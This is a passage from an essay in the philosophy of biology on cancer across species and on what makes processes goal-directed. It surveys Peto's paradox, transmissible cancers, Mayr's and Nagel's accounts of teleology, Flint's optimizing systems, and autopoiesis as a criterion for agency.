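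In 2025 researchers argued over whether Peto's paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed 263 species in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* and found that malignant tumours are more common in larger ones. They also found that birds and mammals with a history of rapid change in body size have less cancer than their present size predicts. An Asian elephant, for example, has about the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), a study of 292 species, found a link between body mass and malignancy only after adjusting for length of pregnancy.

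Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto never said cancer was unrelated to size. He was puzzled that it increases with size so much less than the number of cells would predict. This seems right, and Butler and colleagues' own finding about elephants agrees with it.

The data are too noisy to show how much malignancy increases with body mass across species. Most of the animals died in zoos, and the typical species has only 30 to 40 post-mortem examinations. If 3% of a species have malignant tumours, 30 examinations will find none about 40% of the time. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed the main datasets and found that malignancy rises weakly with mass in mammals, while deaths from cancer fall slightly. They consider Peto's paradox unresolved.

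Within a species, cancer risk rises with size. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that cancer deaths increase with body weight among dog breeds, perhaps because breeders produced giant dogs faster than protection could evolve. Across mammal species, the number of mutations per cell varies only about threefold while body mass varies 40,000-fold. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, and *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) attributes much of the bowhead whale's cancer resistance to unusually good DNA repair. Selection on whole animals has apparently strengthened the controls on cells wherever bodies became large.

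### Four accounts of what goes wrong

On the standard account, cancer results from mutation followed by selection among cells. Some of the best evidence comes from treatment. Chronic myeloid leukaemia depends on one abnormal protein, made by two fused genes. The drug imatinib blocks this protein, and most patients go into remission. When the leukaemia returns, its cells often carry a new mutation that stops the drug from binding. The account is weaker for eyelid skin, because it doesn't by itself explain why cells with driver mutations function normally there.

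Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto attribute cancer to a fault in the tissue. In their tissue organization field theory, cells divide unless something restrains them, and cancer begins when the signals between a tissue's layers break down. In 2004 their group tested this in rats by exposing mammary cells or the supporting tissue to a carcinogen and then combining the two. Tumours formed only when the supporting tissue had been exposed, whether or not the mammary cells had. A year later Daniel Medina and Frances Kittrell ran a similar experiment on mice with a different carcinogen and found that the supporting tissue was not a major target. The theory also doesn't easily explain why some inherited mutations greatly raise the risk of particular cancers.

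Paul Davies and Charles Lineweaver proposed in 2011 that cancer is a reversion to an ancient program, from a time when animals were loose colonies of cells. If so, tumours should rely more on old genes. In 2017 Anna Trigos and colleagues found that genes shared with single-celled organisms are more active in several kinds of tumour, and genes that arose with animals are less active. But the genes for cell division are among the oldest, so any fast-growing tissue should show some of the same pattern. A better test would look for features of early colonies that rapid growth alone can't explain.

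Michael Levin, whose planarian work is discussed above, suggests that cells pursue large goals, such as the shape of an organ, only while they share electrical signals with their neighbours. A cell that loses contact returns to the goals of a single cell and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. When his laboratory depolarized scattered cells in tadpoles, pigment cells elsewhere multiplied and invaded other tissues without any carcinogen. Making cells' voltage more negative reduced the tumour-like growths that cancer genes cause in tadpoles.

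These experiments show that voltage can influence growth, but they don't show that lost contact causes most cancers. Cells of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, connect through gap junctions into a network that helps them survive radiation. Levin could reply that these cells are connected to each other and not to the body, but he would then have to specify in advance which connections count.

Moving cancer cells into healthy surroundings tests all these accounts, because the last three suggest that the right surroundings or signals should make the cells behave normally. Mintz's cells did become normal. In 2004 Konrad Hochedlinger, Rudolf Jaenisch and colleagues put the nucleus of a mouse melanoma cell into an egg and obtained stem cells that formed many normal tissues. But mice carrying these cells developed cancer sooner than the strain that had supplied the melanoma. Surroundings can evidently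 override some changes for a time, but lasting mutations matter too. The accounts may well be compatible, with mutation explaining why a clone keeps its behaviour and tissue organization explaining why most clones remain harmless.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers can outlive their hosts, which makes them harder to describe as a body breaking down than ordinary cancers, which die with the host. Dogs transmit one of these, a genital tumour, by passing living cancer cells to each other when they mate. Adrian Baez-Ortega, Elizabeth Murchison and colleagues compared 546 of these tumours in 2019 and concluded that all descend from one animal that lived 4,000 to 8,500 years ago. At least five times, the cells have replaced their mitochondria, the structures that supply most of their energy, with mitochondria from their hosts. Healthy dogs often clear the tumour within months,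 usually after it has had a chance to spread.

Tasmanian devils spread a facial cancer by biting, and it usually kills them. In 2006 Anne-Maree Pearse and Kate Swift found the same rearranged chromosomes in tumours from different devils. One devil had an unusual chromosome in its healthy cells that was missing from its tumour, so the tumour could not have come from its own body. Biologists found a second, unrelated contagious cancer in devils in 2014. Softshell clams also have a contagious cancer, a leukaemia that affects up to 95% of some populations. Aktipis and colleagues described its origin as unclear in 2015, but Michael Metzger and colleagues showed that year that it too spreads when cancer cells pass from one animal to another.

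Transmissible cancers are a problem for any account in which the surrounding tissue is the whole cause of cancer, because a few cells from one dog can grow into a tumour in another dog whose tissues were healthy. The dog cancer also can't be only a failure of the first dog's body, because that dog died thousands of years ago. The cell lineage now lives as a parasite, although whether it counts as an individual organism depends on what makes something a self-maintaining whole.

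### Two target sets in one system

Suppose a tumour contains a billion cells, treatment kills 99.9% of them, and the survivors double every two months. The tumour is back to its old size in about 20 months. Under Flint's definition of an optimizing system, this relapse is also recovery from a large perturbation.

The patient's body may have been moving towards a different set of states, in which the organ works and the tumour is gone. Both descriptions apply to the same atoms, so "the patient is an optimizing system" is too vague to be true or false unless we specify whether the target belongs to the body or to the cell line. There may also be more than two levels to consider. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that cells in advanced tumours may evolve to cooperate, so a colony of cancer cells could have a different target from any single cell.

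Whether a cell line has a target set depends on how its state is defined. If the state includes every mutation, the cell line arguably has none, because selection can carry tumours in different directions and those in two patients will never match. If the state is only the number of living cancer cells, both tumours grow towards the limit that space and blood supply allow. Flint similarly defined a full-grown tree by its size and ignored the pattern of its branches.

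Whether the system stays in its target set also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Within one Tasmanian devil, the cancer usually kills the animal and the tumour cells die with it, so neither the body nor the tumour stays in its target set. Across all the devils in Tasmania, the cell line has persisted through the death of host after host. It would still die out if it killed every devil, whereas the dog tumour has lasted for thousands of years in animals that mostly survive it.

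The cell and body levels need not conflict. In an old person's oesophagus, *NOTCH1*-mutant cells can fill most of the lining while its thickness and cell density stay normal. Their spread would show up in a count of genotypes but not in a measurement of thickness.

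## Teleonomy and the test for goal-directed processes

A tumour that grows back after treatment returns to its old size, just as a tipped-over shoot returns to nearly upright. Whether either has a goal depends on what makes a process goal-directed, and twentieth-century biologists and philosophers proposed two main tests. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr looked for an evolved program inside the organism, while a group of philosophers looked at how a system responds to disturbance.

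### Pittendrigh's word and Mayr's program

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained that his colleagues would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. They were wary of teleology, or explanation by purposes, because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one, and because it reminded them of vitalism and of theories in which evolution heads towards a goal. Pittendrigh coined "teleonomic" so that they could call a system end-directed without implying any of this. He unfairly blamed Aristotle for the idea of causes in the future, since Aristotle distinguished what a thing is for from what produces it.

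Other biologists soon gave "teleonomy" different meanings. Jacques Monod used it for what he saw as the project of every living thing, passing on its own organization. George Williams used it for the study of what traits are for. Mayr's meaning was narrower. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that, in Mayr's sense, an evolved program guides a teleonomic process to an end point, where it stops. A salmon's journey, for example, ends at the stream where it hatched.

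Mayr thought of the program mainly as instructions in DNA. It exists before the process begins, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. He called a program closed if the genes fix it completely and open if learning can modify it. He disagreed with the cyberneticists, who had equated purpose with negative feedback. In his view, feedback only makes a process more precise.

A falling stone and a cooling piece of iron also reach end points, but only because of physical laws. Mayr called such processes teleomatic. Evolution is not teleonomic either, because no program guides it. A stag's antlers have a function, but they are not teleonomic because they are not a process and so cannot be directed towards a goal.

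The requirement that the process stop fits the salmon better than the control of body temperature, which Mayr also counted as teleonomic. A bout of shivering ends, but the regulation continues until the animal dies.

### Plasticity, persistence and the marble

Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel wanted a definition of goal-directedness that would cover people, mindless organisms and machines such as homing torpedoes. Nagel, who gave the best-known version, called it the system-property view. On this view, a goal-directed system is plastic, meaning it can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points, and persistent, meaning it corrects itself when something pushes it off course.

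Nagel's standard example was the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90%. (That figure is right for plasma, but whole blood is nearer 80% water.) The kidneys remove more water from the blood after a long drink and less after heavy sweating, when the muscles also release some of their water into the blood.

But a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back if pushed. Nagel admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would meet these two conditions, in which case calling a process goal-directed would tell us almost nothing about it. He therefore added Sommerhoff's condition of orthogonality.

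### What orthogonality requires

Nagel requires the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. If x ranges over X and y over Y, every pair (x, y) in X × Y must be possible.

For the marble, let x be its distance from the bottom of a round bowl and y the force pulling it back. The force at 2 cm is always about twice the force at 1 cm, so the possible pairs of x and y lie on a line instead of filling a rectangle. Nagel contrasted this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms spread and close the steam valve. If someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

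Nagel never made clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries five answers in *Goal-directed systems and the good* and finds a problem with each.

| What must be independent | Problem |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches as the temperature changes |
| Two forces that restore the goal state | Admits a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it |
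| Two restoring forces that are also coordinated | Excludes the control of blood water, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
| The disturbing force and the restoring force | Excludes most real cases, because a working regulator matches its correction to the disturbance |
| The same two forces, apart from any balance that the system itself creates | Admits the marble, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance |

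The third answer would probably also exclude body temperature, if Kanosue was right that unconnected groups of neurons control it.

Nagel settled on the last answer. Bedau's objection to it is weaker than it looks, because an unhitched governor still has arms that can spread, while a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. A weight on a spring is a better counterexample. When the spring is unhooked, the weight can be in any position whatever the spring's length. When the two are hooked up again in a jar of syrup, the weight returns to the same place after every push. The system passes the final version of the condition, yet it is no more goal-directed than the marble.

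The toy body from the section on homeostasis shows why the condition is so hard to get right. With a natural fading rate of 1 and proportional control at a gain of 9, its temperature error e follows

de/dt = −e − 9e − d = −10e − d

where d is the cold wind. A mug of coffee with no control at all follows the same equation if it exchanges heat with the room ten times as fast as the uncontrolled body. Nobody could tell the two apart from their temperatures, whatever wind blew on them. One would have to look inside, or switch off the heating and see what changes. Orthogonality was an attempt to describe that internal difference, so a definition that includes it no longer depends on behaviour alone.

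### Cases that divide the two views

| Case | Mayr's test | Nagel's test |
|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes, unless orthogonality excludes it |
| Water content of blood | Yes | Yes |
| Knee reflex | Yes, because it is programmed | No, according to Nagel |
| Clock | Yes, according to Mayr | Yes for the width of its swing, no for the time it shows |
| Plankton that follow light | Yes | Yes, with constant light as the goal |
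| Salmon whose home stream has dried up | Yes | Doubtful, because it can't reach the goal |

The knee reflex is a poor example for Nagel's argument that Mayr's test admits too much. The doctor's tap stretches the thigh muscle, which shortens in response and makes the leg kick. In a standing person, the same reflex helps keep the knee from buckling, so it may well be part of a persistent system, even though a single kick on an examination table doesn't look like one.

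The clock is a better objection. Mayr wanted to count it as teleonomic because people can build a program into a machine. But a clock runs as automatically as a stone falls, and Nagel argued that Mayr could not consistently exclude automatic processes and keep the clock. A clock that someone sets an hour fast stays an hour fast, so by Nagel's own test it is not directed toward showing the right time.

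The philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. He wrote that experiments with lamps show their goal is constant light, while the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators. A lamp should move the plankton even in a tank without predators, so the goal of a behaviour can differ from its benefit to the animal.

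Searches for things that don't exist are the hardest for the system-property view to explain. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, cite Israel Scheffler's examples of the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, which can't provide a searcher with any feedback. Douglas Ehring added that Nagel's definition can't account for impossible goals, because it requires the system to be able to reach its goal. Mayr can explain the salmon's behaviour by its program, which exists whether or not the stream does. To explain the search for the Grail, he has to use a separate category, purposive behaviour, in which the animal or person has a mental picture of the goal.

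### Objections to the program and to the behavioural test

Nagel's main objection to Mayr was that nobody can see the program, so people must have some other way to judge whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we recognize it. That seems right, since people recognized gold by its colour and weight long before they knew that its atomic number is what makes it gold.

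His own objection is stronger. Mayr's program is supposed to start the process and encode its goal, but whether a gene is active often depends on signals from its surroundings. Octanol, for example, can make a planarian regenerate with two heads from then on without changing its DNA. Mayr could answer that the program allows for both forms, but then it doesn't determine which one a particular worm will restore, so it doesn't encode that worm's goal.

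Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) object in *Mistakes in action* that requiring a genetic program for goal-directedness would settle a scientific question in advance, since some bird species learn their songs and others inherit them. Mayr meant his open programs to cover learning, so the objection doesn't apply to his account unless "open program" is too vague to exclude anything, as Nagel suspected.

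The same behaviour fits many goals, which is a problem for the behavioural test. A heating system that keeps a house at 20 °C might have the goal of a warm house or only of a warm thermostat. Holding a candle under the thermostat rules out the first, because the rest of the house then goes cold. But an experimenter has to think of using the candle, and a different experiment might separate two more possible goals, the temperature of the thermostat's case and the position of its switch. Okasha therefore thinks it is better to look inside the system.

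### Direction from a surrounding field

In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that a goal-directed entity moves within a larger physical structure, which they call a field, that guides it from wherever it is. A sugar gradient guides a bacterium this way, and the sound of a ship guides a torpedo. The field explains persistence because it is still there after something knocks the entity off course, and plasticity because it covers many starting points. An organism can also contain fields, such as the circulating hormones that direct its organs.

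Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?*, note that a heat-seeking missile is goal-directed on this account in the same way as a bacterium. Babcock and McShea also count gravity as a directing field, so they seem bound to accept that the marble is goal-directed.

Babcock and McShea grant that internal mechanisms are crucial, yet they locate the guidance entirely outside the organism. They are right that a bacterium in a uniform solution has nothing to steer by. But gravity is the same for every part of a seedling, and the shoot grows up while the root grows down. The field provides information about which way is down, and the plant's own cells determine which way each part grows. This suggests that external guidance is only part of the explanation.

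### Measuring goal-directedness

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and measure the two features. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G the number that bring the entity closer to the goal, and R the share that would do so by chance. It is 0 for random movement and 1 for an entity that always moves closer. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the extra length of path for each extra unit of starting distance. An entity that always goes straight to its goal has a Q of 1.

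They applied both measures to *E. coli* swimming up a gradient of attractant, and to a person searching by touch for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. When the person's finger was between one and two units from the source, 89 of 136 moves went closer. Given the plate's edges and grid lines, the share expected by chance was 0.38, so P was 0.44. For the bacteria, P was mostly about 0.04, since only about 52% of their half-second moves went up the gradient. The bacteria scored higher on plasticity, at 0.71 compared with 0.18 for the person.

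Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species, because the tasks were so different. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The plasticity figure for the bacteria is uncertain because it depends on an arbitrary finishing line, and moving the line changed the figure from 0.71 to 0.50. It also includes only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, which probably favours direct routes among those that started far away.

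The measures can't identify goal-directed systems, as Lee and McShea acknowledge. A marble in a bowl of syrup moves straight to the bottom from any starting point, so it scores a perfect 1 on both.

### Selected effects and mistakes

Many philosophers exclude the marble because its tendency to reach the bottom of a bowl has no history of natural selection. On selected-effects accounts, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

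These accounts also explain malfunction. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, even if it no longer pumps. The system-property view has trouble with malfunction because, as Bedau points out, a faulty regulator would count as directed towards whatever wrong state it maintains.

But the selected-effects account is about functions, and the plankton show that a function can differ from a goal. Some robust outcomes also lack a suitable history of selection. Selection presumably never favoured two-headed planarians, yet they regrow both heads when cut. Treating this as a by-product of selection for regeneration in general explains why planarians can regenerate, but not why these ones regrow two heads. A mouse that formed by chance, identical to a real one atom for atom, would also have no functions on this account, although it would still shiver in the cold.

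Nagel held that an item has a function only if it belongs to a system directed to some goal and the function contributes to that goal. To allow for mistakes, Hill and colleagues add that the system must act towards the goal and that the item's contribution must be appropriate and timely.

Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein that blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call such a signal a marker. A marker can be reliable without being perfect, so platelets can form a harmful clot that blocks an artery. The plankton's light is presumably a marker too.

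A marble that stops against a crumb hasn't made a mistake, so this does separate the marble from the platelets. But a clot is a mistake only by the standard of keeping the animal alive. Hill and colleagues take it as agreed that organisms have survival goals, and they intend to describe goal-directedness before explaining it. That order is reasonable, but their account doesn't yet explain what makes survival a goal.

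In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for the standard of error in how well an organism's own habits and goals fit together. Their example is an infant who has often found a toy in one place, watches someone hide it in another, and still reaches for the old place. The error is a conflict between the infant's own ways of acting, so identifying it requires no evolutionary history. Others derive the standard from an organism's need to maintain itself, a proposal that leads to autopoiesis.

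DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that claims of biological agency, including Levin's, make sense only if they implicitly treat organisms as having minds. Clotting is a good counterexample, because one can say that a clot formed too late without supposing that platelets want anything. Defenders of agency can add that if specks of dust began to chase one another, researchers would not be satisfied with simple attraction and repulsion as the explanation and would look for sensors and motors inside the specks. This is a fair point about evidence, but the critics could accept it, since the sensors and motors would then explain the chasing.

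### Whether the cases belong together

Mayr and Nagel disagreed about the definition, but both assumed there was one kind of thing to define. Okasha doubts this for three reasons. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology rarely use the term "goal-directed". The supposed examples range from an embryo's development to writing an article, and understanding how a salmon finds its stream doesn't help explain how a salamander regrows a leg. From an early age, people also see purposes where there are none, so the examples may have in common only that they remind us of someone trying to do something.

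He thinks the most promising remaining idea is that every goal-directed system contains an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps bring it about. But this idea fits some of the clearest cases badly, such as the resting activity that *E. coli* maintains, which no molecule in the cell represents.

The second reason is too strong. Integral control explains exact adaptation in *E. coli* and may also explain how the BMP pattern fits a halved frog embryo, so understanding one does help with the other. But many other supposed examples of goal-directed processes lack this mechanism, which suggests that there are several useful kinds of process, each narrower than "goal-directed".

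### Robust convergence and the marble

Flint's definition of an optimizing system is very close to the system-property view, but it has no condition like orthogonality. His target set corresponds to Nagel's goal state. His wide basin of attraction corresponds to plasticity, since the system reaches the target from many starting states, and his requirement that it still do so when disturbed corresponds to persistence. Without orthogonality, the marble qualifies as an optimizing system, for the same reason that it troubled Nagel.

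Physicists have long studied this sort of convergence without calling it purpose. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* compares their search for stability results in mechanics with arguments about persistence in biology. Nagel thought counting such cases as goal-directed would make the concept superfluous. Flint counts a ball rolling down a valley as a weak optimizing system, but he doesn't claim the ball has a goal. The marble therefore refutes his definition only if "optimizing" is supposed to mean what Nagel meant by "goal-directed".

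Anyone who wants the definition to exclude the marble can't just restore the missing orthogonality condition, because no version of it has worked. Appealing to the fact that somebody chose the target set doesn't help either. Bedau points out that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not make the marble goal-directed, and that undiscovered organisms presumably already have goals. He concludes that any purely descriptive account will fail, because whether a system has a goal depends partly on whether the result is good.

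Flint's measure of retargetability comes closer to what Nagel wanted. A governor has a separate part that links engine speed to steam, and a small adjustment to it makes the engine hold a different speed just as firmly. Moving the marble's resting place requires tilting or reshaping the whole bowl. But the weight in syrup also has a separate part, the hook that holds its spring, and moving the hook gives the weight a new resting place. Retargetability excludes the weight only if moving a hook is too large a change to count, and Flint gives no unit for measuring the size of a change.

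## Autopoiesis and self-maintenance as a criterion for agency

A clot that blocks a healthy artery is a mistake only if staying alive is the standard. Selected-effects accounts take that standard from evolutionary history, but a mouse that formed by chance would have no such history, and a blocked artery would still kill it. Some biologists and philosophers therefore look for the standard in how an organism maintains itself from one moment to the next.

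Accounts that use self-maintenance as a criterion for agency start from autopoiesis, or self-production. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the early 1970s to define living things by their organization rather than their particular chemistry. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer divides the definition into two parts. In self-production, a network of processes makes components whose interactions keep the network going. In self-individuation, the system builds and maintains its own boundary.

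A living cell makes its own working parts and its own boundary. Its enzymes make the fatty molecules of its membrane, and the membrane stops the enzymes and their ingredients from drifting apart. A car factory makes cars, but other firms make its machines and walls.

Maturana and Varela at first rejected talk of purpose. They argued that whatever happens in a cell follows from its structure at that moment, and that purposes exist only in the description given by an observer who compares the cell with its surroundings. On this view, a biologist who says the membrane's purpose is containment is describing a way of looking at the cell, not something in it.

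### A system with something at stake

Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis gives an organism a purpose of its own, drawing on Hans Jonas, the philosopher who had criticized the cyberneticists. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing without doing anything, a cell lasts only as long as it replaces its decaying parts. Enactivists, who trace mind back to this self-maintaining activity, call the condition precariousness. Because the cell can break down, some events are good or bad for it, independently of any observer.

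*With Kant, Beyond Kant* traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who described an organism as a thing whose parts are cause and effect of one another. Kant thought we can make sense of such a thing only by imagining a plan of the whole, and since nature contains no planner, he treated purpose as a guide for research. His modern successors argue that the dependence of the parts on one another is enough without a plan, and that it is a physical fact about the organism.

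Autopoiesis alone is all or nothing, so a starving bacterium is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that move it towards the limits of its survival from those that move it away, and acts to reverse the dangerous ones. Like allostasis, this means acting before the damage is done. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call such additions extensions of the original theory, "perhaps even departures" from it. "Departure" seems the better word, because the theory now includes purpose.

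Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, dispute the idea that organisms sense the limits of their own survival. Their objection is fair, since *E. coli* swims towards food by comparing its current concentration with that of a moment ago, which doesn't measure how close the bacterium is to starving. But adaptivity needs only a signal that usually accompanies the danger, like the markers that platelets respond to.

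### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, built a definition of agency on these ideas in 2009. They set three conditions.

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. If an observer had to draw the line, the definition of one agent would depend on another agent, and so on without end. A gas fails because only its container holds it together.
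- **Asymmetry of interaction.** At least some of the time, the system changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other.
- **Norms.** The system's own organization sets a standard by which the interaction can succeed or fail. A Parkinson's tremor fails here, because it comes from the person's own body but meets no such standard.

Asymmetry is the hardest to define. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy, but a gliding bird steers with tiny movements while the wind does most of the work. Looking for the statistical cause of the movement doesn't help much either. After the first instant, a person diving off a cliff and a person who slipped off it fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and his co-authors therefore write

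dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

where S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and p is one of the conditions on which F and G depend. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third holds only for a limited time, and it lets the system change p. The diver's leg muscles change p from "standing on rock" to "falling", and gravity does the rest. They admit that this account is incomplete.

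The definition applies to one interaction at a time. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten meets the first and third conditions, since warmth keeps it alive, but it is not the agent because its mother controls the interaction. If the kitten crawls towards her, it is presumably the agent in that interaction.

### Closure of constraints

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio gave a more exact account of self-maintenance in 2015, and Alvaro Moreno and Mossio developed it in a book the same year. They define a constraint as something that affects a process but is not changed by it while the process lasts. An enzyme, for example, is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. Over a longer time the enzyme decays, and another process has to replace it. If another constraint governs that replacement, the enzyme depends on that constraint. A set of constraints is closed when each member depends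 on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it.

A toy cell with two constraints shows how this works. Let m be the amount of membrane and e the amount of enzyme that makes it, both equal to 1 in a healthy cell. Measuring time in hours,

dm/dt = 0.1(e − m)

so the membrane loses a tenth of itself per hour and the enzyme replaces it. If at least half the membrane is present, it holds in the ingredients for new enzyme, and

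de/dt = 0.2(1 − e)

With less than half, the ingredients leak out, no new enzyme forms, and de/dt = −0.2e.

The enzyme and the membrane each last much longer than the processes they constrain, since an enzyme completes a reaction in a fraction of a second, but neither lasts without the other. Half the membrane is lost in about 7 hours without the enzyme, and half the enzyme is lost in about 3.5 hours without the membrane.

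| Membrane left after an injury | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | Passes 0.5 after about an hour and returns to 1 |
| 0.40 | Climbs to 0.49 in about three and a half hours, then falls to 0 |

The second cell repairs itself for three and a half hours but still dies, because its enzyme runs down first. The edge of the basin is at about 0.41, a value that follows from how the two parts depend on each other, not from anyone's choice.

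The glass dish that holds the cell also affects what happens inside it but doesn't depend on the cell, so the dish is outside the closure. A grain of waste pigment is outside it too, because the cell makes the grain but nothing in the cell depends on it.

This cell has closure without adaptivity, because it makes membrane in the same way whether it is safe or dying. If the enzyme worked twice as fast whenever the membrane was below its normal amount, the cell would recover even from 0.3. That change is ordinary negative feedback, and closure adds a reason why the amount of membrane matters to the cell.

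Closure also explains function without appealing to history. As Barandiaran and Rama describe it, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and vessels all depend on its pumping, and the heart in turn depends on them. These organs need blood pumped at a certain rate, so a heart that fails to pump at that rate functions badly. The heart of the mouse that formed by chance would therefore have a function, and perform it, from its first beat.

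### Six cases

| Case | Converges despite disturbance (Flint) | Produces and maintains itself | Acts to avoid breaking down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes, after a light puff | Partly | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glider | Rarely | Yes, on Beer's reading | No |
| Virus particle | Yes, while it assembles | No | No |
| Octopus guarding her eggs | Yes, towards hatched eggs | Yes, until she dies | No |

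A candle flame melts wax, the wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour melts more wax. The rising hot gas also draws in fresh air. Each process depends on another and enables another, and each would stop alone, so the flame closely fits the first clause of the 2009 definition. Closure of constraints is a stricter criterion, and the flame fails it because the wick constrains the flow of wax but the flame destroys the wick instead of remaking it. The flame also does nothing different when the wax is about to run out.

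A hurricane is harder to exclude. Its winds increase evaporation from the sea, the vapour condenses and heats the storm's core, the warm core keeps the pressure low, and the low pressure drives the winds. The pressure pattern lasts for days, while a parcel of air passes through the storm much faster, so the pattern looks like a constraint that the storm maintains. A defender of closure can answer that the pressure and the winds are a single pattern, not two constraints that produce each other. This may be right, but then the test depends on how one counts constraints.

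The glider comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that John Conway devised. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, or if it is already on and exactly two are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells, with a border of "off" cells, that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Randall Beer first analysed the glider as an autopoietic system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). Beer and his co-authors have since mapped it as 352 processes linked by 5,912 dependencies. Thirty-two of those processes make waste that the glider sheds, and they are outside the closure, like the pigment grain.

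They used this network to derive the exact conditions under which a glider survives its next step, which they say nobody had done before for a system that maintains itself. I calculate from their totals that the glider survives in about one in 800 of the possible arrangements of nearby cells.

That figure weights every arrangement equally, and in most of them about half the cells are on. A glider survives forever on an otherwise empty grid.

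*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sorts the disturbances a glider can meet into those that destroy it and those that don't. A glider that survives ends up in one of its 16 possible configurations, sometimes pointing in a new direction, and does nothing to regain its old course. It therefore counts as an agent if autopoiesis is enough for agency, but not if agency also requires adaptivity.

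Outside a cell, a virus particle doesn't make or repair anything. Inside a cell, the host makes the virus's parts with machinery that the virus doesn't produce. Yet viruses can converge very reliably on the same structure. In 1955, Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Robley Williams separated the protein and RNA of tobacco mosaic virus, recombined them, and obtained rods that could infect plants.

In many octopus species, the female stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, which release hormones, from brooding females. They abandoned their eggs, started to eat again and lived much longer. The animal's own organization therefore brings about her death, and guarding the eggs fails by the standard of self-maintenance.

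### Reproduction

For Maturana and Varela, reproduction was secondary, because a thing has to exist before it can reproduce. Mules are alive although they are almost always sterile. This is a good reason to leave reproduction out of the definition of life, but it doesn't explain why octopuses starve while guarding their eggs, which selected-effects accounts explain easily.

In 2011 Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied that parent and offspring belong to one organization that extends across generations, and that guarding eggs has a function because it maintains this organization. But extending the organization across generations may also make viruses count as self-maintaining. A virus's genes specify its protein coat, and the coat protects the next copy of the genes, so each depends on the other across generations.

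A defender of the autopoiesis criterion can point out that octopuses make their own ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, while viruses rely on their hosts' ribosomes. This difference is real but one of degree, since humans rely on other organisms for vitamin C. Transmissible cancers, such as the one found in dogs, also make their own ribosomes, so they meet the criterion better than viruses do.

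### Whether survival is the only goal

A person on hunger strike and a brooding octopus are plainly agents, but neither is acting to survive. The need to survive also leaves most choices open. It rules out drinking poison, but it doesn't settle whether to walk left or right round a tree. Barrett asks whether norms that only forbid things can be enough.

Barandiaran and Rama answer that behaviour has a self-maintaining organization of its own. Repeating a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. A network of interdependent habits has its own conditions for continuing, so an action can be good or bad for the network as well as for the body. On this account, a hunger striker could be protecting a way of life while harming the body.

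The reply explains the striker but makes the criterion looser, because a habit such as smoking also maintains itself. Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that only a complex web of habits counts, but smoking can be closely tied to the rest of a person's day. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk points out that the three conditions of 2009 don't mention being alive, and uses them to argue that groups of people can be agents. Those who find that absurd will conclude that the conditions are too broad.

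López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to tighten the criterion by separating four properties that others run together:

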